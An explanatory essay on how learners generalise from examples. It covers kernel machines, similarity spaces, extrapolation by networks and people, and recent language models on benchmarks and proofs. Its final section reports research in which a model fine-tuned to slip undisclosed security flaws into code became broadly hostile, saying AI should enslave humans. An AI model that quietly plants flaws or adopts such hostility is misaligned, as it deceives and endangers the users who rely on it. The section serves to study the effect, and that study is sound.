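Real networks have layers of finite width, and their kernels change during training. Pedro Domingos proved a result that covers them too, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). By adding up the changes that training makes to the output for x, he showed that the final output is the untrained network's output plus a weighted sum, over the training examples, of the *path kernel*, which is the tangent kernel accumulated over the course of training. The result holds for any number and arrangement of layers,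 provided that the output varies smoothly with the weights, the measure of error varies smoothly with the output, and the learning steps are very small.

The result is correct, but it uses "kernel machine" in a weaker sense than usual. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed kernel and one weight for each training example. Here each example's weight is an average over the course of training that depends on the tangent kernel for x, so the weight can differ from one x to the next. The path kernel also depends on all the training data. We can't work out which inputs the network will treat as similar without following its training, or at least knowing how it went.

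A tiny network shows how the kernel changes. Let f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), where v, u₁ and u₂ are weights. Its tangent kernel is

v²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′) + (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)(u₁x₁′ + u₂x₂′).

Suppose the correct output is x₁. If the weights start small, with u₁ equal to u₂, the kernel weights the two features equally. Training moves v and u₁ to about 1 and u₂ to about 0, so the kernel becomes approximately 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. The relevant feature now counts twice as much as the other, similar to how attention stretches a dimension in Nosofsky's model.

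A network whose kernel never changed would have to rely on the measure of similarity it started with. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tested this case by calculating the exact fixed kernel of an infinitely wide image network. On a standard set of small photographs, it was about 6 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same design. The small gap suggests that the design already contains much of the useful bias, at least for small pictures. The gap may reflect what ordinary networks gain by changing their measure of similarity as they learn, though the two also differ in other ways, such as the randomness of training.

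### Do networks and people find the same things similar?

Researchers can't observe a person's psychological space directly, but they can inspect a network's, because its coordinates are the outputs of its units. Peterson et al. (2018) compared the two using people's ratings of how similar photographs are. Networks trained to name the objects in pictures predicted the ratings surprisingly well but missed some of their structure. Giving each of the network's features its own weight recovered much of this structure, and the adjusted spaces also helped to predict which new categories people would find hard to learn.

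The need for new weights suggests that the networks had learned many of the respects in which people compare pictures, but weighted them differently. Agreement that depends on new weights is weaker, because a network can have thousands of features, and weighting them freely can fit almost any set of ratings. The weights therefore have to be tested on pictures that were not used to choose them.

Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) asked whether distances within the networks also obey something like Shepard's law. They measured the distances between natural images in 26 varied vision models and compared them with people's judgements of similarity. In every model, judged similarity fell along a convex curve as distance grew, and the models' spaces closely matched the human ones.

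Unlike Shepard's distances, these don't come from the judgements they are supposed to explain. But their scale need not match what people see, and the same is true of the image model that Ji and colleagues used for the tangrams. The consistency across 26 models makes a lucky choice of scale less likely, though models trained on similar pictures could well share a distortion.

A match between a network's similarity space and people's does not show that the two arose in the same way. Many vision models learn from pictures that people have labelled. If two pictures are both labelled "dog", training will tend to move them closer together in the network's space, and people will probably also rate the animals as similar. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the categories that the labellers already had.

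## Can a learner that relies on similarity predict beyond its examples?

Suppose a customer knows the price of every order from one loaf to ten at a bakery that charges 2 euros a loaf, so her examples are x = 1 to 10, with y = 2x. She wants to predict the price of twenty loaves. The nearest neighbour rule uses the most similar order, ten loaves, and predicts 20 euros. Averaging all ten prices, each weighted by e^(−d), where d is the difference in number of loaves from the new order, gives 18.8 euros. A straight line fitted to the ten prices gives 40 euros.

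The table also includes a kernel machine that uses the same exponential as its kernel, fits every example exactly and has its constant b set to zero.

| Loaves | Nearest neighbour | Weighted average | Kernel machine | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 10 or 12 | 11 | 9.8 | 11 |
| 11 | 20 | 18.8 | 7.4 | 22 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.8 | 0.001 | 40 |
| 100 | 20 | 18.8 | 0 | 200 |

The methods roughly agree between the examples, but beyond them the first three stop following the trend, for two reasons. An average with positive weights always lies between the smallest and largest values it averages, so no such average of these prices can exceed 20. This average stays at 18.8 because each further loaf shrinks all ten weights by the same fraction. The kernel machine adds up its examples' contributions without dividing by the total weight, so its prediction falls back to b as they all fade. If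 the programmer had set b to the average price, the predictions would have drifted to 11.

The straight line is right only if the baker keeps charging the same price per loaf. If he gives away every loaf after the tenth, the ten examples don't change, but the nearest neighbour rule is right. As Goodman pointed out, for any next point, some curve passes through it and all the examples.

A method that uses a kernel can still follow a trend beyond its examples. With the kernel K(x, x′) = xx′, a kernel machine's predictions form a straight line. But this kernel is a strange measure of similarity, because it gives 10 and 20 a score of 200, and 10 and itself a score of only 100. The methods that fail to follow a trend are those whose measure of similarity decreases with distance, as Shepard's does.

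### Why the examples run out

Local methods can still do well if examples lie close to every case that might come up. Covering a scale from 0 to 10 with one example per unit takes 10 examples. Covering two such scales with one example per unit square takes 100, and the equivalent for ten scales takes ten billion. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), Richard Bellman coined *curse of dimensionality* for the problems caused by this exponential growth in volume.

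In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux give a formula for how many examples a wide class of methods that average nearby examples need. If such a method reaches a certain error with n examples in one dimension, it needs about n^((4+d)/5) to reach the same error in d dimensions. A method that needs a thousand examples in one dimension would therefore need about a million in six and a billion in eleven. The number grows more slowly if the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, because only the surface's dimensions matter to a method that compares near neighbours alone.

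A learner that relies on similarity needs more examples when the answer changes more often. Bengio and colleagues show that if a Gaussian kernel machine has to change its answer 200 times along a line, it needs at least 100 examples. The rule that birds migrate if they are both white and large, or neither, is the two-feature case of a harder problem. Suppose birds have d yes-or-no features, and a bird migrates if it has an even number of them. A kernel machine that uses equally wide Gaussians centred on possible birds needs at least 2^(d−1) of them, which is 524,288 for twenty features. A learner that preferred rules with short descriptions could find this rule from far fewer examples, because it fits in a sentence.

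### What counts as extrapolation?

*Interpolation* usually means predicting inside the range of the examples, and *extrapolation* means predicting outside it. In one dimension, the range runs from the smallest example to the largest. In several dimensions, the usual substitute is the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the examples, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. If the examples are points on a flat board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

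Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that the common claim that neural networks only interpolate is false under the convex-hull definition. They cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the examples unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions that is roughly 11 trillion.

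They found the same with photographs. A network trained on the ImageNet collection represents each picture by 512 numbers. With only 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of new ImageNet pictures fell inside the hull of the million training pictures. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30. Adding more numbers can only move pictures out of the hull, so practically no new picture is inside when all 512 are used.

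The eight kinds of berry in the last section are a simpler example. The red, round, soft kind lies outside the hull of the other seven because no mixture of them is exactly red, round and soft, and the same reasoning applies to each kind. A learner who predicts the taste of a kind she has not tried is extrapolating in this sense, even if she has often tasted red berries, round berries and soft ones.

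This settles the claim about networks, but it does not show that they can do anything remarkable. The nearest neighbour rule correctly classifies most handwritten digits, which also lie outside the hull, yet it can't even continue the baker's prices. Balestriero and colleagues themselves concluded that the definition is a poor guide to how well a model generalises.

### Position in the learned space

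In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the convex hull should be measured in the space the network has learned, which has far fewer dimensions than the network has units. Suppose two units respond to a position x with strengths e^(−x²) and e^(−(x−1)²). The examples at x = 0 and x = 1 produce the responses (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1). An item at x = 0.5 produces (0.78, 0.78), but the midpoint of the line joining the two examples' responses is (0.68, 0.68). The responses follow a curve, so an item positioned between two examples falls outside their hull.

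To undo such bending, he trained a second network to compress the activity of 128 units into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy at recognising digits or small photographs. Measured in these numbers, most new pictures lay inside the hull. However, compressing data into few dimensions can make outlying points look central, as Balestriero and colleagues showed with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy removes much of this concern, because the compressed version kept what the network needed for its task.

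His more important result is that distance to the nearest training example reliably predicted whether the network classified a picture correctly, and being inside the hull did not. He could test this with sixteen numbers because about half of the new pictures then fell inside the hull. The networks were small and the pictures were easy, but the networks behaved as a learner that relies on similarity should.

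The learned space may also be useful only for what the network learned. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. In the space defined by its tangent kernel, training separated these five digits clearly but left 5 to 9 overlapping.

### Straight lines from neural networks

Unlike the weighted average, neural networks can also predict values outside the range of their examples' answers. Many use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces, which bends only where some unit switches on or off. Beyond the last bend, the function continues in a straight line. Suppose a network has learned the squares of the numbers 1 to 10 and joins the last two, 81 and 100, with a straight piece.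 If it continues that piece, it predicts 290 for the square of 20 instead of 400.

The network's predictions must eventually follow a straight line because of how it is built. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens soon after trained networks move outside their training data. They proved it for infinitely wide two-layer networks, along any direction away from the origin, and observed it in experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Just outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions, so the networks failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

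They did extend linear functions when the examples lay in every direction from the origin. If one input was always the same or always positive, the errors were much larger. This is reasonable, since a customer who has only bought white bread can't learn from her receipts what brown bread costs. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) proposes the name *hyperpolation* for prediction in a direction in which the examples do not vary.

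Networks with other units extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the function they are learning. However, a network's behaviour isn't always easy to predict from its units. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, rises in a nearly straight line on one side and flattens out on the other. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, report a GELU network whose predictions diverged from the target on both sides. In all these cases, the network's predictions far from the data depend largely on its design and little on the examples.

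### How people extend a function

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) gave 108 students a version of the baker's problem. In each of 200 training trials, the students saw a bar showing the amount of an unknown substance, predicted how much arousal it would cause, and then saw the right answer. The training amounts ranged only from 30 to 70. The students then made predictions for amounts across the whole scale, from 0 to 100, and were not told the answers. The true relation was a straight line for a third of the students, an exponential for another third, and a quadratic that peaked at 50 and fell on both sides for the rest.

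Inside the training range, the students missed by an average of 3.2 on a scale of 250. Outside it, their answers went well beyond any they had seen, usually in the right direction, but they regularly guessed too low for the straight line and too high for both curves. The quadratic fell from 177 at the edges of the training range to about 2 at the ends of the scale. The students who followed it down on both sides predicted on average about 63 at one end and 81 at the other. A straight line continued from the edge, at the curve's slope there, would reach 77.

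Some students differed from the average pattern. Of the 36 who learned the quadratic, 29 extended it on both sides of the training range, a few of them almost perfectly. Five extended it on one side only. The other two kept giving answers from the edge of the training range, much as the nearest neighbour rule does.

DeLosh and colleagues compared four models. One learned only associations, which spread to similar amounts along a gradient, and its predictions stayed too close to the trained answers whatever its settings. Two models that learned a general formula did not reproduce the pattern of errors. The best model was a mixture that retrieves the answer for the most similar trained amount, then adjusts it using the slope between neighbouring examples. For twenty loaves, it would retrieve the price of ten, 20 euros, and add 20 more because the price rises by 2 euros per loaf.

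People seem to use similarity to find a starting point and a simple rule to extrapolate from it. The rule isn't always a straight line. The dissertation *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* reports that people tended to rely on their prior beliefs when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well.

### Local generalisation

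In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, distinguished degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by trying every possibility doesn't generalise, because it meets nothing new. *Local* generalisation is the ability to handle new cases of a known kind after seeing a dense sample of them, as when a program trained on many pictures of cats and dogs sorts new ones. *Broad* generalisation covers a wide family of tasks, including situations the designers could not foresee. His example is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. *Extreme* generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and he thought only living things had achieved it.

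In 2019, Chollet argued that machine learning had been concerned with local generalisation since the 1950s. His argument fits the mechanisms above, because a learner that fits a curve through its examples needs them to be dense, and the curse of dimensionality means that the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

But whether a new case is close to the examples depends on how the learner describes it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on the function sin x, a wave that repeats every 2π, using values of x between −π and π. When they tested it between π and 3π, its average error was 156 per cent of the average size of the correct answers, which is worse than always predicting zero. An identical network that received each x as the pair (sin x, cos x) did equally well on the training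 range, but its error on the test range was only 0.3 per cent. In these coordinates, x = 1 + 2π (about 7.28) is the same point as x = 1, so the second network's test inputs all lay within the range of its training examples.

The comparison is slightly unfair because one of the new coordinates is the answer. The experiment shows that the description matters, but not that a network will discover a good one. A ninth-degree polynomial also stays within about 1 per cent of the wave over the training range and then departs from it. If the polynomial had been the true function, the second network would have been wrong by almost 100 per cent. Aguilar and colleagues prove that when two candidates differ by much less than the noise in the data, no test on the training range can reliably tell them apart. Examples from just beyond that range can distinguish them.

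A good description of the data is not always enough. Taking logarithms of both x and x² turns the curve into a straight line, but large values of x still lie outside the range of small ones. A line fitted to the logarithms for x from 1 to 2 extended the function to 10 with an error of about 3 per cent. TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables of data, was given the same logarithms and was wrong by 85 per cent, because its predictions stayed within the range of answers it had seen. The pair (sin x, cos x) had helped TabPFN predict the wave because it made the new cases coincide with old ones.

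### Short sums and long ones

In the same way, some procedures make distant cases similar to familiar ones. To add two numbers on paper, we work from right to left, and what we write in each column depends only on its two digits and whether there is a carry. That gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible situations, all of which occur in sums of three-digit numbers. A sum of hundred-digit numbers is much longer, but each of its columns is one of these 200 situations.

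*Length generalisation* is the ability to handle inputs of any length after training on short ones. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, often lack it when they learn arithmetic from scratch. According to *Position Coupling* (2024), they typically learn to add only up to the length they trained on. One reason is that a transformer labels each digit with its place in the sequence, and the labels for later places did not appear in training. *Position Coupling* proposes giving the same label to digits that belong together, such as those in the same column, which helps the network add longer numbers.

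He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, trace the problem to what a learner's next step depends on. If it depends on a position or a count, longer inputs keep producing values the learner has never seen, and its training does not determine what it will do with them. They connect this to grue, whose definition depends on a date. If the next step depends only on whether two things are the same, a long input contains nothing new. In their test, a transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error was guessing by length 50. Their own machine learned from strings of at most five symbols and then, with a larger memory, reversed a string of a million. But they designed the memory themselves and the machine had only to learn how to use it, so the useful description again came from outside the learner.

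A learner can also reach distant cases by a series of short steps. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a transformer learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. It then solved sums one digit longer, trained on its answers, and repeated this until it could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. Each round required only local generalisation. The method relies on nearly all the answers being right, because the next round trains on them.

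The choice of examples also matters. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, found that training on longer inputs can be exponentially more efficient than adding more short ones. More training on the same lengths can even do harm. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), a transformer's performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse, apparently because the network was adapting too closely to the length it was trained on. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the decline considerably.

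### What Shepard's law leaves open

Shepard's law gives the strength of generalisation at each distance within a given psychological space. If a customer has learned that ten loaves cost 20 euros, this should therefore carry over less strongly to an order of twenty than to one of eleven. That is a reason to doubt that twenty loaves also cost 20 euros, but not a reason to expect a price of 40. The law is about whether a new item shares a known consequence, and it doesn't describe how a consequence changes from item to item, so it can't fully explain how the students extended a function.

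Shepard's law also assumes that the learner already has a space in which to measure similarity. Violet is next to red on the circle of hues, much as x = 7.28 and x = 1 are at the same point in the wave's coordinates, but scaling only records that space. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) note in *Representation Learning* that learning a representation and then applying a kernel machine to it amounts to learning the kernel. They argue that assuming similar inputs have similar outputs is useful but can't overcome the curse of dimensionality alone, so a learner also needs general assumptions about how the world is organised, such as that a few separate factors produce most of what it observes.

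Two learners can therefore follow the same exponential law but differ greatly in how far they extrapolate. A hundred-digit sum is close to the examples of a learner that represents sums column by column, but far from the examples of one that represents them by the positions of their digits.

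## What do today's models do with cases unlike their training data?

The experiments with sine waves and long sums mostly used small networks whose makers knew what was in the training data. A modern *language model* is a transformer trained to predict the next word over a large share of the text on the internet, and then usually trained further to reason step by step before it answers. Nobody can read all that text to check whether it contains something similar to a given question. Researchers instead invent new tasks, count how often a task appears in samples of web text, or look for what the questions a model gets wrong have in common.

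### Unfamiliar games

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1 per cent.

The designers wanted each game to be unlike the others and unlike existing video games, so they used program length to measure similarity. If two games each take a 100-line program to solve, but a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar. This is a practical measure related to Chater and Vitányi's distance, on which two things are close if a short program turns one into the other.

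The scores then rose very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and an ARC Prize table gives 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6, released in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 70.3 and 100 per cent on the two set-ups.

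Both set-ups use the same games, so the games' unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gap in scores. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted one it also keeps its reasoning from one request to the next. A model that keeps losing its reasoning will play badly even if it generalises well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already traced GPT-5.6's low scores to this difference between the set-ups.

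Astra wrote down rules for each game in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and the required order of moves. A player relying on overall similarity would instead have repeated whatever had worked in the game that looked most like the new one. On the adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, so it was not relying on blind trial and error. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that makes the same procedure explicit. Its agents try short batches of actions to test a hypothesis about the rules, then record it as confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard with an open model and no training on the test games.

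A model can do well on such a test without generalising far from its training data. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer can have a model generate puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The training data then contains puzzles similar to those in the test. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given a grid of numbers, reasoned that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but nobody had told the model that it was looking at an ARC puzzle.

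Developers could have made practice games for ARC-AGI-3 too, and the program-length test compares the games only with each other, not with anything a company generated for training. Even so, a model that has practised on thousands of games still has to discover the rules of each new one. I take the result as strong evidence that these models don't simply answer from the nearest stored case. It is weaker evidence about how far their skill at discovering rules extends, since, as ARC Prize points out, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by the symbolic models of the games and thought the key question was how robust the ability is (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

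### New proofs

Open problems in mathematics are certainly new cases, because there is no proof to copy. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, that in any network without a bridge (a link whose removal would cut the network in two), some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning that probably no efficient method can do it. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

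Like a hundred-digit sum, a long proof can be unlike any other and still consist entirely of familiar kinds of steps, because each one applies a known rule of inference. But the rules of inference don't determine the next step, as the rules of addition do. They allow many steps at every point, most of them useless. Adjusting the most similar known proof wouldn't yield a new construction, so the models must have found some other way to choose among the steps. They may choose by a learned sense of which steps look promising, which would still rely on similarity, but between individual steps rather than whole proofs.

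Failed attempts at a proof also do little harm, because a checker can discard them. A model that finds a proof in only one attempt out of a hundred has a 95 per cent chance of finding one in 300 attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* proposed in the spring that reasoning models succeed where they have enough knowledge of the field and an exact test of correctness. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the proofs fit that proposal. They fit less well with the paper's remark that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation were still well out of reach.

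### Near twins

A person who relies on a model for everyday work needs it to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped in families of four that differ only in details like names or layout, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries, but the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in total, averaged 85.8 per cent.

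Getting sixteen in a row right is a demanding standard even for people, who answered the original question of each family correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get sixteen in a row right only 21 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The figures therefore don't estimate how often a model fails at ordinary tasks.

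How the failures are distributed matters more for similarity. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 per cent chance of getting a single question right four times out of four. If it always passed or failed all four questions in a family together, the figure for whole families would also be 93.8 per cent. If its results on the four questions were independent, the figure would be 0.938 to the fourth power, or 77.4 per cent. The actual figure was 80.5 per cent, so knowing that the model failed on one question is little help in predicting how it will do on another that people regard as nearly the same.

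The failures also follow a pattern. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models tested failed on the same variant, with 78 errors in 108 attempts. The other three variants produced only 11 errors in total. So that variant differs from the others in some way that affects the models, but nobody has identified the difference. The models seem to have a common measure of similarity between questions, which differs from ours. Models and people also had roughly opposite difficulties. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

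In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or had accepted a false premise. We would expect this error from a learner that relies on overall resemblance, since an altered riddle shares nearly all its words with the original. People make it too. When asked about an event that never happened, three people out of four named a real treaty. The 8 per cent figure is approximate because another language model sorted the errors, but most failures clearly had a different cause, with about 73 per cent coming from misperceiving a picture.

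### Common and rare tasks

Familiar material had a much larger effect a few years ago. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "loaf" becomes "mpbg", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "nqch". People writing online mostly use shifts of 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2.

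A shift of 2 lies between shifts of 1 and 3, so GPT-4 couldn't even interpolate. It had evidently not learned a general procedure that works for any shift. Similarly, GPT-4 sometimes managed to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

McCoy and colleagues checked that the rare tasks weren't simply harder. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32 per cent in reverse. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted lists of numbers about equally well either way, at 82 and 80 per cent. GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was likely text, decoding 51 per cent of ciphers that hid a likely sentence and 13 per cent of those that hid an unlikely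 one.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was among the first models trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models at several of these tasks, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent when the hidden text was improbable to 92 per cent when it was probable. It also took longer to decode improbable text.

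Models can now mostly do such tasks, whether common or rare, if they can reason at length. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families of mathematical and symbol-manipulating questions rose from 55.1 per cent with little reasoning to 97.5 per cent with a lot. Reasoning may help by breaking the task into steps. A model that decodes letter by letter needs only to find the letter two places before each one, which is much closer to its training than decoding a whole sentence in a rare cipher. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how common each task was, so frequency could still affect the remaining errors. On pictures, the same extra reasoning raised the model's score only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent.

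*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of five million training documents had affected particular answers, a more direct way to find out what a model drew on than counting how often a task appears in web text. For questions of fact, the influential documents often contained the answer. For mathematical questions, such as the slope of the line through two points, they usually didn't, but showed how to do that kind of calculation in a formula or a piece of code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. On the mathematical questions, then, the models carried over what they had learned from cases that were similar in method rather than in content.

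### Rules or examples?

Psychologists have long asked whether people classify things by a rule about one feature or by overall resemblance to remembered examples. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) turned this question into a test for machines in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. For example, a learner is told that a green diamond is a "dax" and that a purple circle and a purple diamond are both "feps", and must then classify a green circle.

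Colour alone explains all three labels, and a fep can be either shape, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule will answer "dax", as people usually do. But the green circle matches the dax in colour and one fep in shape, so a learner that goes by overall resemblance has no clear preference. If similarity is multiplied by e^(−1) for each mismatch, Nosofsky's exemplar model gives "dax" a probability of 0.42.

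Dasgupta and colleagues compared this condition with one in which the learner had never seen a circle. A learner that uses a rule should do equally well in both, but their neural networks did not. One network judged whether film reviews were favourable, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When it had never seen the word in training, it classified 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly. When it had seen the word only in reviews of one kind, it classified 30 per cent of the reviews of the other kind correctly, even though the extra examples were consistent with the right rule.

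Those networks weren't transformers. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave transformers the same problem in two ways. A transformer can learn from examples during training, which changes its weights, or read them in its *context* without changing its weights. The context is the text it is given when it answers. Small transformers that learned the examples in training always followed the rule. When the examples were in the context, the models split their answers evenly between the two labels, as a learner that compares examples would.

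A large language model with 70 billion weights, pretrained on web text, partly followed the rule even when the examples were in its context, while one with a billion weights went almost entirely by resemblance. Chan and colleagues could also get a small transformer to follow rules in context by pretraining it on problems that required them. They suggested that ordinary language has enough rule-like structure to teach a large enough model to do the same. So how much a transformer relies on overall resemblance depends on what it has learned from. The ARC-AGI-3 results look like the same trend taken much further, since Astra's examples of how a game works were all in its context.

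### The price of a broad sense of likeness

A learner that treats many things as alike can generalise widely, but it may then mix them up. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, calculated the trade-off between generalising and telling items apart. They simplify Shepard's idea that similarity fades with distance by counting two items as similar if they lie within some range of each other. Beyond that range, the system can't tell near from far. Let b be the share of the space within range of a typical item.

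In the generalisation task, the system sees two random items and a third, and has to say which of the two is closer to the third. If exactly one of them is in range, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), the system answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses. Its success rate is therefore

1/2 + b(1 − b).

In the identification task, the third item is identical to one of the first two, and the system has to pick out which one. It succeeds if the other item is out of range. If the other item is also in range, which happens with probability b, the system chooses at random and is right half the time, so its overall success rate is 1 − b/2.

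| Share of the space in range (b) | Which is closer? | Which is the same? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Widening the range improves generalisation until the range covers half the space, but it always makes identification worse, and this loss grows with the number of items. When the range covers half the space (b = 0.5), the chance of identifying the right item is 0.75 with two items, 0.47 with four and 0.25 with eight.

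Nurisso and colleagues found limits of this kind in real models. They asked three small language models questions such as whether someone born in 1580 or someone born in 1620 was born closer to 1850. Accuracy fell when the third date was far from the other two, as though the models could not tell distances apart beyond some 70 or 80 years. Subtracting the dates gives the right answer at any distance. As Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge, the theory assumes that a system compares whole items and doesn't build its answers out of parts. It therefore limits a model only while the model answers by similarity.

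This may help explain the uneven results on Humanity's First Exam. A model can reason its way through a cipher one letter at a time, but if its representation of a picture has merged a bunch of overlapping keys, later reasoning can't separate them. Misjudged positions and miscounted objects accounted for more than half of wrong answers. But nobody has tested this explanation on the exam itself, and a lack of visual detail would produce similar errors.

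### Alike in what respect?

Models can also generalise widely in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of one narrow fault, in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. On a small selected set of these questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans.

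Flawed code and opinions about humanity have little subject matter in common, but both are things a malicious speaker might say. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI found evidence that this resemblance affects how models generalise. They identified a pattern of activity inside a model that grew stronger after training on flawed code and was otherwise most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern in a normal model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them.

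Human learners who follow the size principle would have generalised much less. All 6,000 examples fit both "write flawed code when asked for code" and "be malicious", but the second hypothesis covers far more behaviour. After so many examples, all about code, such learners should strongly favour the narrower one. Perhaps the model's earlier training outweighed these examples, since in most text someone who quietly sabotages a stranger's work is unkind in other ways too. Surface similarity still had some effect, as the retrained model gave more hostile answers when a question asked for a reply in a code-like format.

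Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on replies containing the same flawed code, but this time the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. That model didn't become hostile. Someone who compared only the replies, without reading the requests, would have predicted the same outcome for both models.
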